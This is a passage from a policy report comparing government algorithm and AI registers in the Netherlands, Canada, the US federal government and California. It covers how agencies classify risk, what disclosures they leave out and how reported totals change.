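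In August 2025 the state secretary accepted the criticism and acknowledged that progress on registration was still insufficient, according to PONT Data&Privacy's summary of the letter, *Room letter with cabinet response to report AI and Algorithm Risks Netherlands* (2025). In another letter that year, the state secretary wrote that the proposed remedy, a legal duty, was not appropriate for now (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The interior ministry preferred to rely on agreements between public bodies, practical help and a common set of rules that auditors can check algorithms against. Ministries also report their progress to parliament each year.

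Several hundred entries were recently added without a law, which gives the ministry's approach some support. But the pace fell by half after the first deadline, and 148 municipalities still list nothing. A legal duty would probably get many of them to register their systems. It would do less about systems that agencies overlook or place in too low a category, because agencies would still identify and classify their own systems, as they do under New York's compulsory scheme. To catch those errors, someone would have to question agencies, as the Court of Audit did in 2024, and go further by checking their answers.

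## Canada: compulsory impact assessments and a register of 409 systems

Canadian federal departments must assess any new automated system that helps decide people's cases, and publish the assessment before using the system. The Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires this. The president of the Treasury Board launched the directive in March 2019, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Ensuring responsible use of artificial intelligence to improve government services for Canadians* (2019). The Treasury Board is a cabinet committee that sets administrative rules for the federal government. Departments must follow the directive unless they obtain an exception, although Parliament did not pass it as a law.

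Departments have published at least 26 compulsory impact assessments. University researchers have listed 303 automated tools, nearly all federal, and the government's AI register has 409 entries. The totals differ so much mainly because the compilers set out to list different things.

### Which decisions the directive covers

The directive covers administrative decisions, which officials make under legal powers and which affect someone's "legal rights, privileges or interests". Granting a permit, admitting a person to the country and approving a drug for sale all count. So does opening an investigation into someone's conduct, even if the person turns out to have done nothing wrong.

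Canada also requires an assessment for systems that only assist an official, so the government's examples include estimating the probability that a transaction is fraudulent, matching records from several sources for an officer to read, and using facial recognition to select people for extra scrutiny. Riksrevisionen, the Swedish audit office, would have classed most of these as decision support and left them out.

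A triage program that sorts applications by complexity is in scope if a machine derived the criteria, but one that only applies legislated rules on age and province of residence is not.

Besides the tax agency and unmodified older systems, the directive exempts national security systems, the auditor general, the privacy commissioner and other officers who answer to Parliament. The Government of Canada still advises departments to comply for national security systems as far as secrecy allows. Departments also do not have to assess pure experiments, but a pilot is in scope if its output contributes to decisions about even a few real clients.

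The Treasury Board has amended the directive several times. A review completed in 2023 extended it to internal services such as hiring, as the Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* announced, so a program that screens résumés for federal jobs now needs an assessment. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed wording for a further review. Departments must now re-approve their published assessments whenever they review them, which the 2023 text did not require.

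### From 106 answers to a level

The Algorithmic Impact Assessment is an online questionnaire. According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, the current version has 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department has done to reduce it.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
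| Type of decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **Raw impact score** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| Other mitigation | 37 | 67 |
| **Mitigation score** | **41** | **77** |

The raw impact score is the sum of the points for risk. If the mitigation score is at least 80% of its maximum, the department deducts 15% from the raw score. The final score, as a percentage of 169, determines the system's level.

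Questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about the system's impact on people, including their rights, health and income. A system with the worst possible answers on the type of decision and its impact, but no points for anything else, would score 60 out of 169, or 36%, which would place it at only Level II of four.

The table shows what each level requires under the 2023 text of the directive.

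| Level | Score | Human involvement | Peer review | Notice to the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | None required | None | None |
| II: moderate | 26–50% | None required | At least one expert | Plain-language notice |
| III: high | 51–75% | A human makes the final decision | At least one expert | Notice and a published description of the system |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | A human makes the final decision | At least two experts | Notice and a published description of the system |

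At Levels II to IV, a department can publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead of consulting experts. It needs its deputy head's approval to run a Level III system and the Treasury Board's approval to run a Level IV system.

Suppose the hypothetical benefits office's risk model gets a raw score of 90, which is 53% of the maximum and puts it at Level III. With a mitigation score of 61 out of 77 (79%), it stays there. With 62 (81%), the office deducts 13.5 points from the raw score, which brings it down to 45% and the model to Level II. That one extra mitigation point would remove the requirement for a human to make the final decision. Officers already decide those 3,000 claims, so nothing would have to change at first. But the office could later automate the decisions without breaking this part of the directive, provided a new assessment still put the model at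 Level II.

The instructions also tell officials to choose the option with the lowest score if they do not know the answer to a question. Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* quotes a question from an early version of the tool: "Who collected the data for training your system?" Under the current instructions, a department that had never asked its supplier would choose the least risky answer. On mitigation questions, the same rule makes the department lose points, but a few points make no difference unless its score is close to the 80% mark.

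Departments complete the questionnaire themselves, once at the start of the design phase and again before the system goes into use. The peer reviewers required at higher levels examine the assessment as well as the system, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat (2025). But a system at Level I needs no peer review, so a department that wrongly scores its system that low avoids the review most likely to catch the mistake. Dutch agencies had a similar incentive to choose a low risk category, although in Canada outsiders can at least examine the published answers.

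### An assessment of employment insurance recalculations

Canada's employment department has a machine-learning system for employment insurance, the federal benefit for people who lose their jobs. It is meant to find cases in which recalculating the benefit would change nothing, according to the register entry quoted in *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026). Officers can then presumably spend their time on the other cases.

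In the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for this system, the department described the system's capabilities by ticking an option that covers analysing large data sets to categorise, process and triage cases. Its answers to the risk questions gave a raw score of 30, and its mitigation score was 29. The final score was also 30, with no deduction for mitigation, and the system was rated Level I.

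On the current scale, 30 points would be 18% of the maximum risk score, well within Level I, and 29 points would be 38% of the maximum mitigation score. The department probably used an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire, which had only 51 risk questions and 34 mitigation questions, so its actual percentages were somewhat different.

At Level I, the department does not have to obtain peer review or notify claimants, and the system may make decisions without direct human involvement. As a safeguard, an officer goes ahead with the recalculation if a claimant asks about their file. But if the model wrongly sets aside a case in which the claimant was due another C$20 a week, a claimant who has not been notified may have no reason to ask. Level I could still be reasonable if such errors are rare, small and easy to reverse, but the score alone is not enough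 to show that they are.

### At least 26, 303 or 409

Canada has no up-to-date official total of published assessments. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, counted 22 in August 2024. The federal open data portal has since added at least three, for a remote-reporting app at the border agency, inspections of employers who hire temporary foreign workers, and facial recognition for passports. The Government of Canada's *GC HR and Pay* (2026) adds a fourth, for a virtual assistant for handling public servants' pay, which brings the total to at least 26 by March 2026.

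Joanna Redden of Western University led the independent count, the Tracking Automated Government register. (A separate British register has the same name.) Toronto Metropolitan University's *New Research Reveals AI in Nearly 300 Canadian Federal Government Projects* (2024) names four other researchers who worked on it. The team spent two years compiling the register from news reports, documents tabled in Parliament and access-to-information requests. In April 2024 it listed 303 automated tools, 95% of them federal, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*.

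In 2025 Kara Beckles, a Treasury Board official, said there was no "full and complete list" of AI in the federal government, according to Global News' *Federal government planning public registry for its new AI projects*. The government published its official register in November 2025, and the 409 systems it listed are still the latest total.

| List | Latest known total | What it is supposed to contain |
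|---|---|---|
| Published assessments | At least 26 (March 2026) | New systems that make or support administrative decisions |
| Redden's register | 303 (April 2024) | Automated tools that outsiders could trace, including some abandoned ones |
| Official AI Register | 409 (November 2025) | AI systems at any stage, from early research to retirement |

When Redden published her list, the portal had only 18 assessments. The Treasury Board told reporters that many government uses of AI have no direct impact on people or businesses. That explanation is fair for some of her entries, such as the food inspection agency's tool for tracking invasive plants and the fisheries department's software for spotting marine mammals in drone images.

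Other tools on her list do concern people but did not need an assessment. The Canada Revenue Agency uses software to predict how a court would rule in a tax case, but the directive does not apply to that agency. National Defence experimented with AI to shortlist job candidates and assess their personalities, but it stopped in March 2021, before the directive covered hiring. The gap between 18 and 303 therefore does not show how many assessments were missing.

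Redden's list was also incomplete. Das and colleagues cite a finding that 4% of the 303 tools, or about 12, had a published government assessment. If the portal held 18 assessments at the time, roughly six had no match on her list. Redden told reporters that the available information often doesn't show when an agency introduced a system or whether the agency still uses it.

The official register includes systems outside the set of assessments, such as AI that has nothing to do with decisions about people and AI at the tax agency. But it lists only AI, so the rule engine in the benefits office could need an assessment and still be absent from the register.

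The official register is not independent of the other two lists either. The Government of Canada assembled it from existing material, including the published assessments, access-to-information requests and answers to parliamentary questions. Redden had also used the last two kinds of source. Departments then checked the data, and officials could also draw on an internal inventory of government services. The rise from 303 to 409 is not a growth rate, because it could reflect better access, broader coverage or 19 months of new projects.

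The 26 assessments equal about 6% of the 409 registered systems, but like the Dutch 5%, this figure does not measure compliance. Only about 160 of the systems are in production, and many of those help staff with translation or legal research, not with anyone's case. The register does not show which systems the directive covers, though the share of those that have been assessed is probably higher than 6%. The law professor Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, suggests linking each entry to any published assessment. With such links and a field for whether the directive applies, a reader could quickly find the covered systems that have no published assessment.

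### What the 409 entries contain

Das and colleagues analysed every entry in the official register. The systems belong to 42 of the more than 200 federal departments and agencies. The others may use no AI, or their AI may not have appeared in the documents officials used to build the register. In New York, by contrast, 39 agencies reported having no tools.

Departments were still developing 44% of the systems, while 39% were in production. They were developing or had developed 43.3% in-house and obtained 38.1% from outside vendors, including 46 systems from Microsoft. According to the register, 21.4% of the systems used personal information, but another 24.4% of entries did not specify what data the system used, so the actual share could be a good deal higher.

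The study's most prominent figure is that 86% of the systems are for internal use. This figure comes from a field that records each system's primary users, who in these cases are government employees, so it does not show how many of the systems influence decisions about the public. Staff use the employment insurance model and a program that identifies people for border officers to search, for example, but both affect people outside government.

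### Border risk scoring and the officer's part in it

Das and colleagues mainly argue that the register presents AI as "reliable tooling" and leaves out most of what people do with it. Many entries mention the promise of faster work or smaller backlogs, but few explain how the agency trains its staff to interpret the output, what happens when the system is wrong, or how much freedom an official has to disregard it.

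Their best example is Fuzzy Search/SSAName3, which the border agency uses to flag high-risk travellers and goods. Fuzzy matching finds similar but not identical records, such as two spellings of one name. The system searches several datasets, then scores and ranks the matches. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register.

A traveller whose name resembles that of a wanted person might get a high score. The officer may have to send everyone with such a score for further inspection, or may be free to check the passport, see that the birth date doesn't match and let the traveller through. Officers might also treat the score as an unwritten rule of thumb. Das and colleagues point out that the entry does not show which of these happens. The register also has no override rate from which to judge how much the flags influence officers.

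The border agency would probably object that some of this has to stay secret. In 2024 it told reporters, about a different project, that disclosing details of its targeting might make it ineffective. That is a good reason to withhold the scoring criteria, but a weaker one to withhold whether officers must act on a flag or how the agency trains them to assess one.

Some entries do mention the human role. The entry for Security Screening Automation, another border agency system, makes clear that people take the final decision but doesn't describe how closely they check the areas of concern that the software identifies.

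The gaps may also have a more ordinary explanation than the one the study emphasises. Officials built the register from documents written for other purposes, and none of its 23 data fields, some of which repeat the same information in French and English, records human oversight. Scassa calls the register a rough set of data for starting a discussion, and suggests recording whether a human oversees each system and at what point. Das and colleagues would presumably reply that a government decides what it can later be held to account for when it chooses the fields. Under either explanation, the government could fill the gap by asking departments about human oversight.

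The study relied on the register's descriptions, not on observing anyone use the systems, so an entry that doesn't mention training or discretion is no evidence that officers lack them. One author did the initial coding and all four then discussed and revised it, but they did not calculate how often independent coders would have agreed. This matters little for the percentages, which mostly come straight from the register's fields, but more for judgments such as whether an entry plays down uncertainty, because another reader might think the same sentence is just brief.

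Leaving a system out of the register is harder to excuse than describing it in too little detail. Das and colleagues could not find Chinook, a much-criticized tool that the immigration department has used to process applications for visas and for study and work permits. It may be listed under another name, or the department may not regard it as AI, but either way an applicant who searches the register for Chinook will not find it.

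### A second version of the register

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (2025) presents the register as a way to inform Canadians about where and how the government uses AI, and to help departments avoid duplicating each other's work. Beckles gave the example of five departments building the same type of tool at once. A short technical description is often enough to prevent duplication, since an official looking for a translation program mainly needs to know that one exists and who built it, but someone whose visa has been refused needs to know how the officer used the software.

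The register leaves out AI embedded in low-risk commercial products such as spellcheckers. Beckles said the government did not want to record every time an analyst uses Microsoft's Copilot to help write an email. Scassa agrees that occasional use may not need to be disclosed, but argues that systematic use in administrative processes should be, for example if a tribunal routinely has AI summarise the evidence. The software could be the same in both cases, so choosing what to register by product would miss the difference.

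The government always intended to replace this first version, and it consulted the public through an online form from January to March 2026. In June it was drafting the second version and was on schedule to publish it by the end of the year, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*. The government promises information about how departments trained each model, look for bias and measure success. It also promises information about "accountability", which could include the officer's role in each decision, but the plan does not specify this.

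## The US federal inventory: a growing list and a changed threshold

US federal agencies must report their uses of AI every year, while Canada has published its register once so far. The agencies reported 3,611 uses for 2025. The yearly totals are hard to compare because OMB, the White House budget office, has changed what agencies must report and which uses they must flag as risky.

### How the duty developed

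In December 2020, President Trump issued Executive Order 13960, which first required federal agencies to list their current and planned uses of AI, except classified or sensitive ones. Two years later, Congress put this requirement into law in the Advancing American AI Act, which also required agencies to share their lists with each other and the public. *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, traces this history.

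The Biden administration added questions about risk to the inventory. In March 2024 OMB issued a memorandum called *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which required safeguards for AI that was "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting". In April 2025, under the second Trump administration, OMB replaced it with the current memorandum, M-25-21, which merged the two categories into "high-impact" AI.

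### What agencies list and what they leave out

OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) defines a use case as a "specific scenario" in which AI advances an agency's work, improves its decisions or benefits the public. An agency lists a use as soon as it starts developing or buying the AI, and lists it one more time after retiring it. The total is therefore much larger than the number of uses in operation. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that agencies had deployed or were piloting 1,818 of the 3,611 listed uses, about half.

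OMB tells agencies to include a use if they are unsure whether it belongs. It exempts the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies, and national security systems elsewhere in government. OMB's *Guidance for 2024 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting per EO 14110* (2024) still required the Defense Department to publish aggregate figures, but the 2025 instructions do not. Agencies may also keep a use off their public lists if the law allows it, but not merely to avoid embarrassment.

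Agencies can report 20 common uses of commercial software in bulk, including sorting email, writing code, drafting documents and summarising long reports. An agency certifies that it uses AI for such a purpose, and one certification can cover all its offices. FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* quotes Eric Ueland, a senior OMB official, as saying that more than three quarters of the major agencies had each given an AI chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. An agency could report all the drafting its employees do with the chatbot in a single line.

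An agency must still list a high-impact commercial use separately, so the influence threshold can determine whether a use gets its own entry. If the hypothetical benefits office bought a chatbot to summarise claimants' medical reports and decided that the summaries were not a principal basis for its decisions, it could cover this use with the general certification for summarising reports. The Department of Veterans Affairs, by contrast, has a high-impact entry for summarising clinical data.

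### Growth of 69% or 105%

Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* puts the growth in reported AI use cases from 2024 to 2025 at 105%. The Brookings Institution's *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts it at 69%. Both use OMB's figures for 2024, but from different versions of the same web page.

On 17 December 2024, the day after the returns were due, OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) showed 1,757 uses at 37 agencies. It did not include the departments of Justice, Education and Transportation or the regulator of credit unions. By 23 January 2025 OMB had added their 376 uses, bringing the total to 2,133.

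| Version of the inventory | Agencies | Uses | Flagged as risky | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024, as of 17 December 2024 | 37 | 1,757 | 227 | 12.9% |
| 2024, as of 23 January 2025 | 41 | 2,133 | 351 | 16.5% |
| 2025, as of April 2026 | 41 or 56 | 3,611 | 445 | 12.3% |

The 105% treats those 376 uses as growth in 2025, although agencies had already reported them for 2024. The 69% is the better figure.

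The late returns matter even more for the flagged uses, because all 124 that OMB added in January came from the Justice Department. Flagged uses had nearly doubled by 2025 compared with the December version, and their share had barely changed. They had risen by only 27% from the January version, while their share had fallen by about four percentage points. A comparison with the December figures therefore shows almost no sign that the threshold had changed.

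The number of agencies for 2025 also varies by source. Brookings counts 41 that documented individual uses, while Government Executive counts 56 "submitting agencies". An agency that uses no AI must still notify OMB, so the other 15 probably sent returns that listed no individual uses. The 2024 count was also 41, but Brookings found that nine agencies reported uses for the first time in 2025, so at least nine from the 2024 list must have dropped out.

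### How much of the growth is new use?

NASA reported 18 AI uses for 2024 and 425 for 2025. A spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency had started to include research and development projects it had previously left out, and that it had not made major changes in its strategy or its actual use of AI.

The rules on research had changed twice. GAO reports that a clarification in the 2024 instructions reduced the totals at NASA and the Department of Energy that year, so NASA's 18 was unusually low. Those instructions excluded research unless it already influenced decisions about individuals or had approval to move into operation. For 2025, OMB also required agencies to list research meant to develop a particular AI application for their own use. A NASA team building a model for the agency's engineers could probably leave it out in 2024 and have to report it in 2025.

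The 407 entries NASA added make up more than a quarter of the government's increase. The inventory grew by 69% overall and by 51% without NASA. The Department of Energy's count rose from 79 uses to 340, after it had also risen and fallen in earlier years. If that increase was a reporting change too, the rest of the government's inventory grew by about 40%.

Some of the remaining growth may also come from better reporting. But Brookings notes that the inventory leaves out AI deployed in agencies by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting team set up in 2025. FedScoop says 2025 was the first year some agencies published separate lists of commercial products. If they moved uses from the main inventory to these lists, the total would understate the growth.

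GAO's 2025 report found that the number of AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and the number involving generative AI rose from 32 to 282. GAO chose agencies that had reported generative AI in one of those years, so the roughly ninefold increase in generative AI uses can't be applied to the whole government. GAO also worked from the agencies' own returns, and its 2024 total equals the sum of the figures for those 11 agencies in OMB's January table, so the report is not an independent check on the inventory.

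### What GAO's audits found

GAO checked the returns for duplicate and missing entries and judged them reliable enough for a general overview. Its audits of particular inventories have been more critical. For fiscal year 2022, GAO found that five of 20 agencies gave comprehensive information for every use they listed, while the other 15 had incomplete and inaccurate data. Most of the entries were planned uses, and agencies reported using AI in only about 200 cases.

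An inventory can be incomplete even if its entries are accurate. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had not listed all its uses of AI. The IRS uses AI to help select taxpayers for audit, among other things.

The Small Business Administration published no inventory for 2021 to 2024, according to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*. Its first inventory, in March 2026, listed seven uses, which officials described as far from full implementation. The agency does not appear in OMB's table for 2024, but the table also omits agencies without AI, so readers could not tell whether the agency had nothing to report or had failed to report.

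These audits show that the inventory is incomplete, but they do not estimate how complete it is across the government. The IRS finding is more worrying than the Small Business Administration finding because a tax agency's undisclosed use of AI could already affect millions of people.

### How the threshold changed

Brookings describes the threshold as moving from AI used to "control or significantly influence" outcomes to AI used as "the principal basis" for them. The difference between the memoranda is less clear-cut, because in 2024 OMB already defined rights-impacting AI as AI whose output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action affecting a particular person or organisation.

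The words "control or significantly influence" came from a separate list of purposes, which included identifying criminal suspects and deciding who is eligible for government services. If AI significantly influenced the outcome for one of these purposes, OMB presumed that the AI affected people's rights or safety. Only an agency's chief AI officer could set the presumption aside, and the officer had to document a risk assessment of that system.

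In 2025 OMB kept a list of purposes but limited the presumption to AI that is a principal basis for a decision. Read literally, this makes the presumption much less useful, because an agency has to settle the hardest part of the definition before the presumption applies. In 2024 it could start from the easier question of whether the AI had significant influence. The chief AI officer is also no longer the only official who can set the presumption aside; another appropriate official can do so and notify the chief AI officer in writing.

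OMB also removed some purposes from the list, including protecting elections, detecting student cheating and determining who is subject to a financial audit. AI used for these purposes can still be high-impact under the general definition, but agencies no longer presume that it is.

OMB wrote "a principal basis", but Brookings quotes the test as "the principal basis". Officials who followed the Brookings wording would apply a stricter test and flag fewer uses. If an officer gives equal weight to a risk score and an interview, for example, the score is a principal basis for the decision but not the principal basis.

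### Which uses lost the flag

To track individual uses, Brookings matched more than 1,000 entries across the two years by agency and name. Agencies had flagged 207 of these in 2024. They kept the flag on 175 (85%), removed it from 32, and added it to eight others, including uses in health care billing and diagnosis.

Agencies justified more than half of the 32 removals by saying that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Nine were law-enforcement uses at the Justice Department. At least one of the downgraded uses involved machine learning to triage threats at FBI field offices.

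Suppose a field office receives reports of 400 possible threats in a day, software ranks them by urgency, and agents start at the top. An agent reads each report before deciding whether to investigate. The ranking significantly influences what the office investigates. In 2024, that would have been enough for the presumption to apply if ranking threats counted as one of the listed purposes. Under the 2025 test, the FBI could argue that what the agent read, not the ranking, justifies each investigation.

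This argument is much weaker for the report that the software ranks 390th. If no agent reads it for several days, the ranking is the only reason for the delay, and people could die if the ranking is wrong. OMB recognises this danger elsewhere in the memorandum, listing an application that "silently declines to take an action" among its examples of risky AI. But an official who asks only what justified agents' decisions could easily overlook the reports that no agent read.

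The matched sample probably doesn't show the full effect of the new threshold. It omits 144 of the 351 uses that agencies flagged in 2024. Some of those 144 may have ended or changed names. The sample also cannot show how many new uses agencies would have flagged under the old wording.

According to FedScoop, agencies placed 110 uses in a new category for AI presumed to be high-impact but found not to be. If they had flagged all 110, the flagged share for 2025 would have been 15.4%, much closer to the 16.5% for 2024. That is an upper estimate of how much these decisions lowered the share, because agencies could also have set aside the presumption for some of these uses under the 2024 rules.

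NASA's new reporting also lowers the flagged share. The agency had one high-impact use when FedScoop asked, so nearly all of its 425 entries add to the total but not to the number flagged. With NASA excluded from both years, the flagged share falls by 2.7 percentage points instead of 4.1. The drop to 12.3% is therefore poor evidence that federal AI has become less consequential.

The increase from 351 flagged uses to 445 is not a good measure of growing influence either, because Veterans Affairs alone went from 145 to 215, about three quarters of the net increase. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* stressed how much the new rules kept from the old ones, and the 85% of uses that kept the flag supports that view. But a 15% removal rate is substantial because the flag determines which uses must have safeguards.

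### Missing information about safeguards

Once an agency deploys a high-impact use, it has to answer nine more questions in the inventory. They cover testing, an impact assessment and its findings, independent review, monitoring, staff training, a fail-safe, appeals and consultation. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required information.

A missing answer does not prove that the safeguard is missing. An agency may have tested its system but failed to fill in the form. Agencies also had to publish their inventories by 28 January 2026 but had until 3 April to put the safeguards in place, so some entries may have been incomplete because the work was unfinished. Still, a person affected by a decision can't learn whether or how to appeal it from an entry that leaves "appeal process" blank.

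Agencies had already struggled to meet the earlier deadline of December 2024. The CIO Council's *2024 AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) reports that 206 of the 227 uses they had flagged by then received extensions of up to a year. They most often needed more time to complete independent evaluations and impact assessments and to reduce emerging risks.

FedScoop reports that several agencies changed their inventories around the April 2026 deadline, adding detail or, in some cases, removing the high-impact label. Removing a label can be a correction, since an agency may learn more about a system while assessing it. NASA said it had initially identified three uses as potentially high-impact but found, after a thorough assessment, that they did not meet the criteria. But an agency that cannot meet the requirements for high-impact uses in time must stop using the AI or obtain a waiver, unless it decides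 that the use is not high-impact.

Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that some agencies had published more detail in 2024. Veterans Affairs, for example, had described how it protected veterans from inappropriate uses. She accepted that the department might still be taking the same care, but said the missing information made her much less confident.

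### Is the narrower threshold better?

OMB argues that safeguards should be proportionate to the risk and that agencies should avoid "unnecessary burden". For each high-impact use, an agency must test the system and document its data, its costs, and its effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone outside the development team must review this assessment, and an official must sign off on the remaining risk. The agency must then monitor the system and offer people an appeal where appropriate.

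This work takes skilled staff, and the extensions in 2024 suggest that agencies did not have enough. If an agency can properly assess only 20 systems, it makes sense to choose the 20 that matter most. A test of "significant influence" could include a search tool that helps an official find the right file, since the official might have decided differently without it. Assessing that tool as carefully as one that scores people for fraud would waste effort.

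Kupor, the director of the government's personnel office, also warns in an August 2026 memorandum that agencies may be harming the efficiency and quality of federal hiring by failing to adopt AI. He gives them template wording for recording a determination that a hiring tool is not high-impact, with blanks for the facts of the case. Agencies must revisit the determination if tests or audits show that human review is not working as documented.

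Critics think the narrower test excludes too much. The research institute Data & Society (2023) had argued in comments on the draft 2024 memorandum that the list of presumed uses should cover more than systems that directly control outcomes. Valerie Wirtschafter, who analysed the inventory for Brookings, called the principal-basis test "extremely narrow". Friedler said it could confuse some officials and give others a loophole. She thinks it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of the decision-making process. That question is closer to California's test of whether a system "assists or replaces" human judgment.

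Kupor's hiring examples show how hard the principal-basis test can be to apply. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job and AI summarises their applications. By his reading, an official's independent review keeps the summaries from being a principal basis. But an official who reads every application in full saves little time with the summaries, so if the agency saves a lot of time, the official is probably relying on them for at least some applicants. The inventory has no field that would show whether officials rely on the summaries.

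The argument about cost is convincing for the safeguards, which are expensive, but much less so for disclosure, because agencies already have to describe most of these uses in the inventory. OMB could keep the narrow test for deciding which systems need a full assessment and ask separately how the AI affects decisions. For the 2024 inventory, OMB asked whether each flagged system could act without direct human involvement in a way that significantly affected rights or safety. It left this question off the 2025 form, although the question was multiple-choice and would have taken agencies very little work to answer again.

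## California: from no high-risk systems to six

California counts a system even if it only assists an official, which requires much less influence than the federal "principal basis" test. Yet the state's first inventory, published in January 2025, listed no systems. The second, in June 2026, listed six in use, including some that agencies had been running for years.

Assembly Bill 302, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2023, required both inventories. Its text is in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, as *California AB 302 (2023)* (2023). The California Department of Technology must list every high-risk automated decision system that a state agency uses, develops, buys or has proposed, and report the list to the legislature each year. For each system, it must describe the decisions involved, the alternatives, any research on whether the system works, the data and the safeguards.

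Legislators had examples in mind before the law passed. *AB 302 (Ward)* (2023), an analysis by staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, cited COMPAS, an assessment tool used in California's prisons. The bill's author said that agencies also used automated systems to detect fraud in unemployment claims and tax filings.

### A definition in two steps

Software must first qualify as an automated decision system. It has to derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and issue a "simplified output", such as a score, classification or recommendation. That output has to be used to "assist or replace" discretionary decisions, meaning those that leave officials some choice, and it has to materially affect people. Spam filters, calculators, databases and other compilations of data do not count.

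The system is then high-risk if those decisions have a legal or similarly significant effect. The law gives housing, education, employment, credit, health care and criminal justice as examples.

The hypothetical benefits office's risk score meets both parts of the definition. Its rule engine probably fails the first, because people wrote the rules. Where those rules only repeat the statute, there is also no discretion to replace. The language model that summarises claimants' medical reports is harder to classify. A summary is simpler than the full report and may well assist the officer, but it isn't obviously the same kind of output as a score.

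The law covers state departments, the parole board, many licensing bodies and the California State University. It does not cover the University of California, the courts, cities or counties. Courts in Los Angeles and Riverside counties are testing an AI tool that drafts orders and research memos, according to CalMatters' *California admits using high-risk AI*, and they do not have to report it.

### A list with nothing on it

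The California Department of Technology surveyed 204 agencies in 2024. Its report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025), gives the number of responses as 197 in one place and 198 in others. It lists six agencies that did not reply, so 198 is probably right. None of the agencies that replied reported a high-risk system.

Journalists at CalMatters, a California news organisation, quickly found reasons to doubt this. The corrections department scores most prisoners on how likely they are to reoffend, and the employment department had used software from Thomson Reuters to score unemployment claims for fraud.

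According to the Legislative Analyst's Office's *The 2022-23 Budget*, the employment department and its contractor reviewed nearly 10 million claims in December 2020 and used fraud scores to flag 1.1 million as potentially fraudulent. The department stopped paying the flagged claims without warning the claimants. At least 600,000 of them, more than half, were legitimate. The widely quoted figure of 600,000 includes only the claims stopped by mistake.

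This does not quite prove that the employment department's answer was wrong, because the survey covered only systems in use during the past year. The department refused to tell CalMatters whether it still used the software, saying the information could help criminals. The corrections department's answer is harder to defend, because the California Office of the Inspector General (2011) had already reported errors in the automated version of one of that department's scoring tools, the California Static Risk Assessment (CSRA).

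Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, told CalMatters that each agency had to decide for itself what the law covered, and that the technology department knew only what agencies reported to it. Legislative staff had estimated that assessing government algorithms under a separate bill would cost hundreds of millions of dollars a year, which seems high if agencies had no high-risk systems to assess. Porat suggested that agencies might be considering future systems that did not meet the definition. But Assembly Bill 302 also covers proposed systems, so agencies should have reported any high-risk systems they had firm plans for.

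Researchers Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson later requested the data behind the first report. They write in a CalMatters guest commentary, *California’s AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026), that they received one spreadsheet, with "no" beside every agency in a column headed "Is ADS used". They saw no evidence that the technology department had inquired further.

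### Six in use, and seven withdrawn

The second report was due by January 2026 and came out in June. According to the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory*, the department surveyed 182 agencies and received 175 responses. It excused the other seven, mostly because another agency had answered for them. The number of agencies fell from the first report because Cal State now counted as one agency instead of 24.

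| System | Agency | What it does | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Corrections | Assesses prisoners' rehabilitation needs | In use |
| CSRA | Corrections | Predicts arrest for a felony after release | In use |
| Parole violation tracking system | Corrections | Recommends responses to violations, and whether to end parole | In use |
| Proctorio | Cal State | Flags possible cheating in remote exams | In use |
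| Turnitin AI detection | Cal State | Estimates whether AI wrote a student's work | In use |
| Fraud Detect | Employment | Scores unemployment claims for fraud risk | In use |
| Cannabis image analyser | Cannabis control | Checks whether packaging might attract children | In development |
| Customised chatbot | Cal State | Helped identify qualified job applicants | Discontinued |

COMPAS and the CSRA were both in use well before the first survey, so the increase from zero to six does not measure how much California's use of automation grew.

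According to CalMatters, the technology department attributes the longer list to a closer review of the responses, including meetings with agencies. This can explain only part of the increase, because the department reviewed submissions from, and interviewed, agencies that had already declared a high-risk system. The review could remove systems from the list, but it could not find one at an agency that had answered "no". The department also let agencies report systems after the deadline, and publicity about the first report may have made some of them more careful.

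The follow-up led six agencies to withdraw seven of the 15 reported systems, and the technology department agreed with all the withdrawals.

Most of the withdrawals look reasonable. The transportation department withdrew two systems it uses for broad research, and the state's stem-cell agency withdrew a cybersecurity tool. The finance department withdrew software for analysing legislative bills. The California Science Center had switched off the automated features of its system and did not plan to turn them on.

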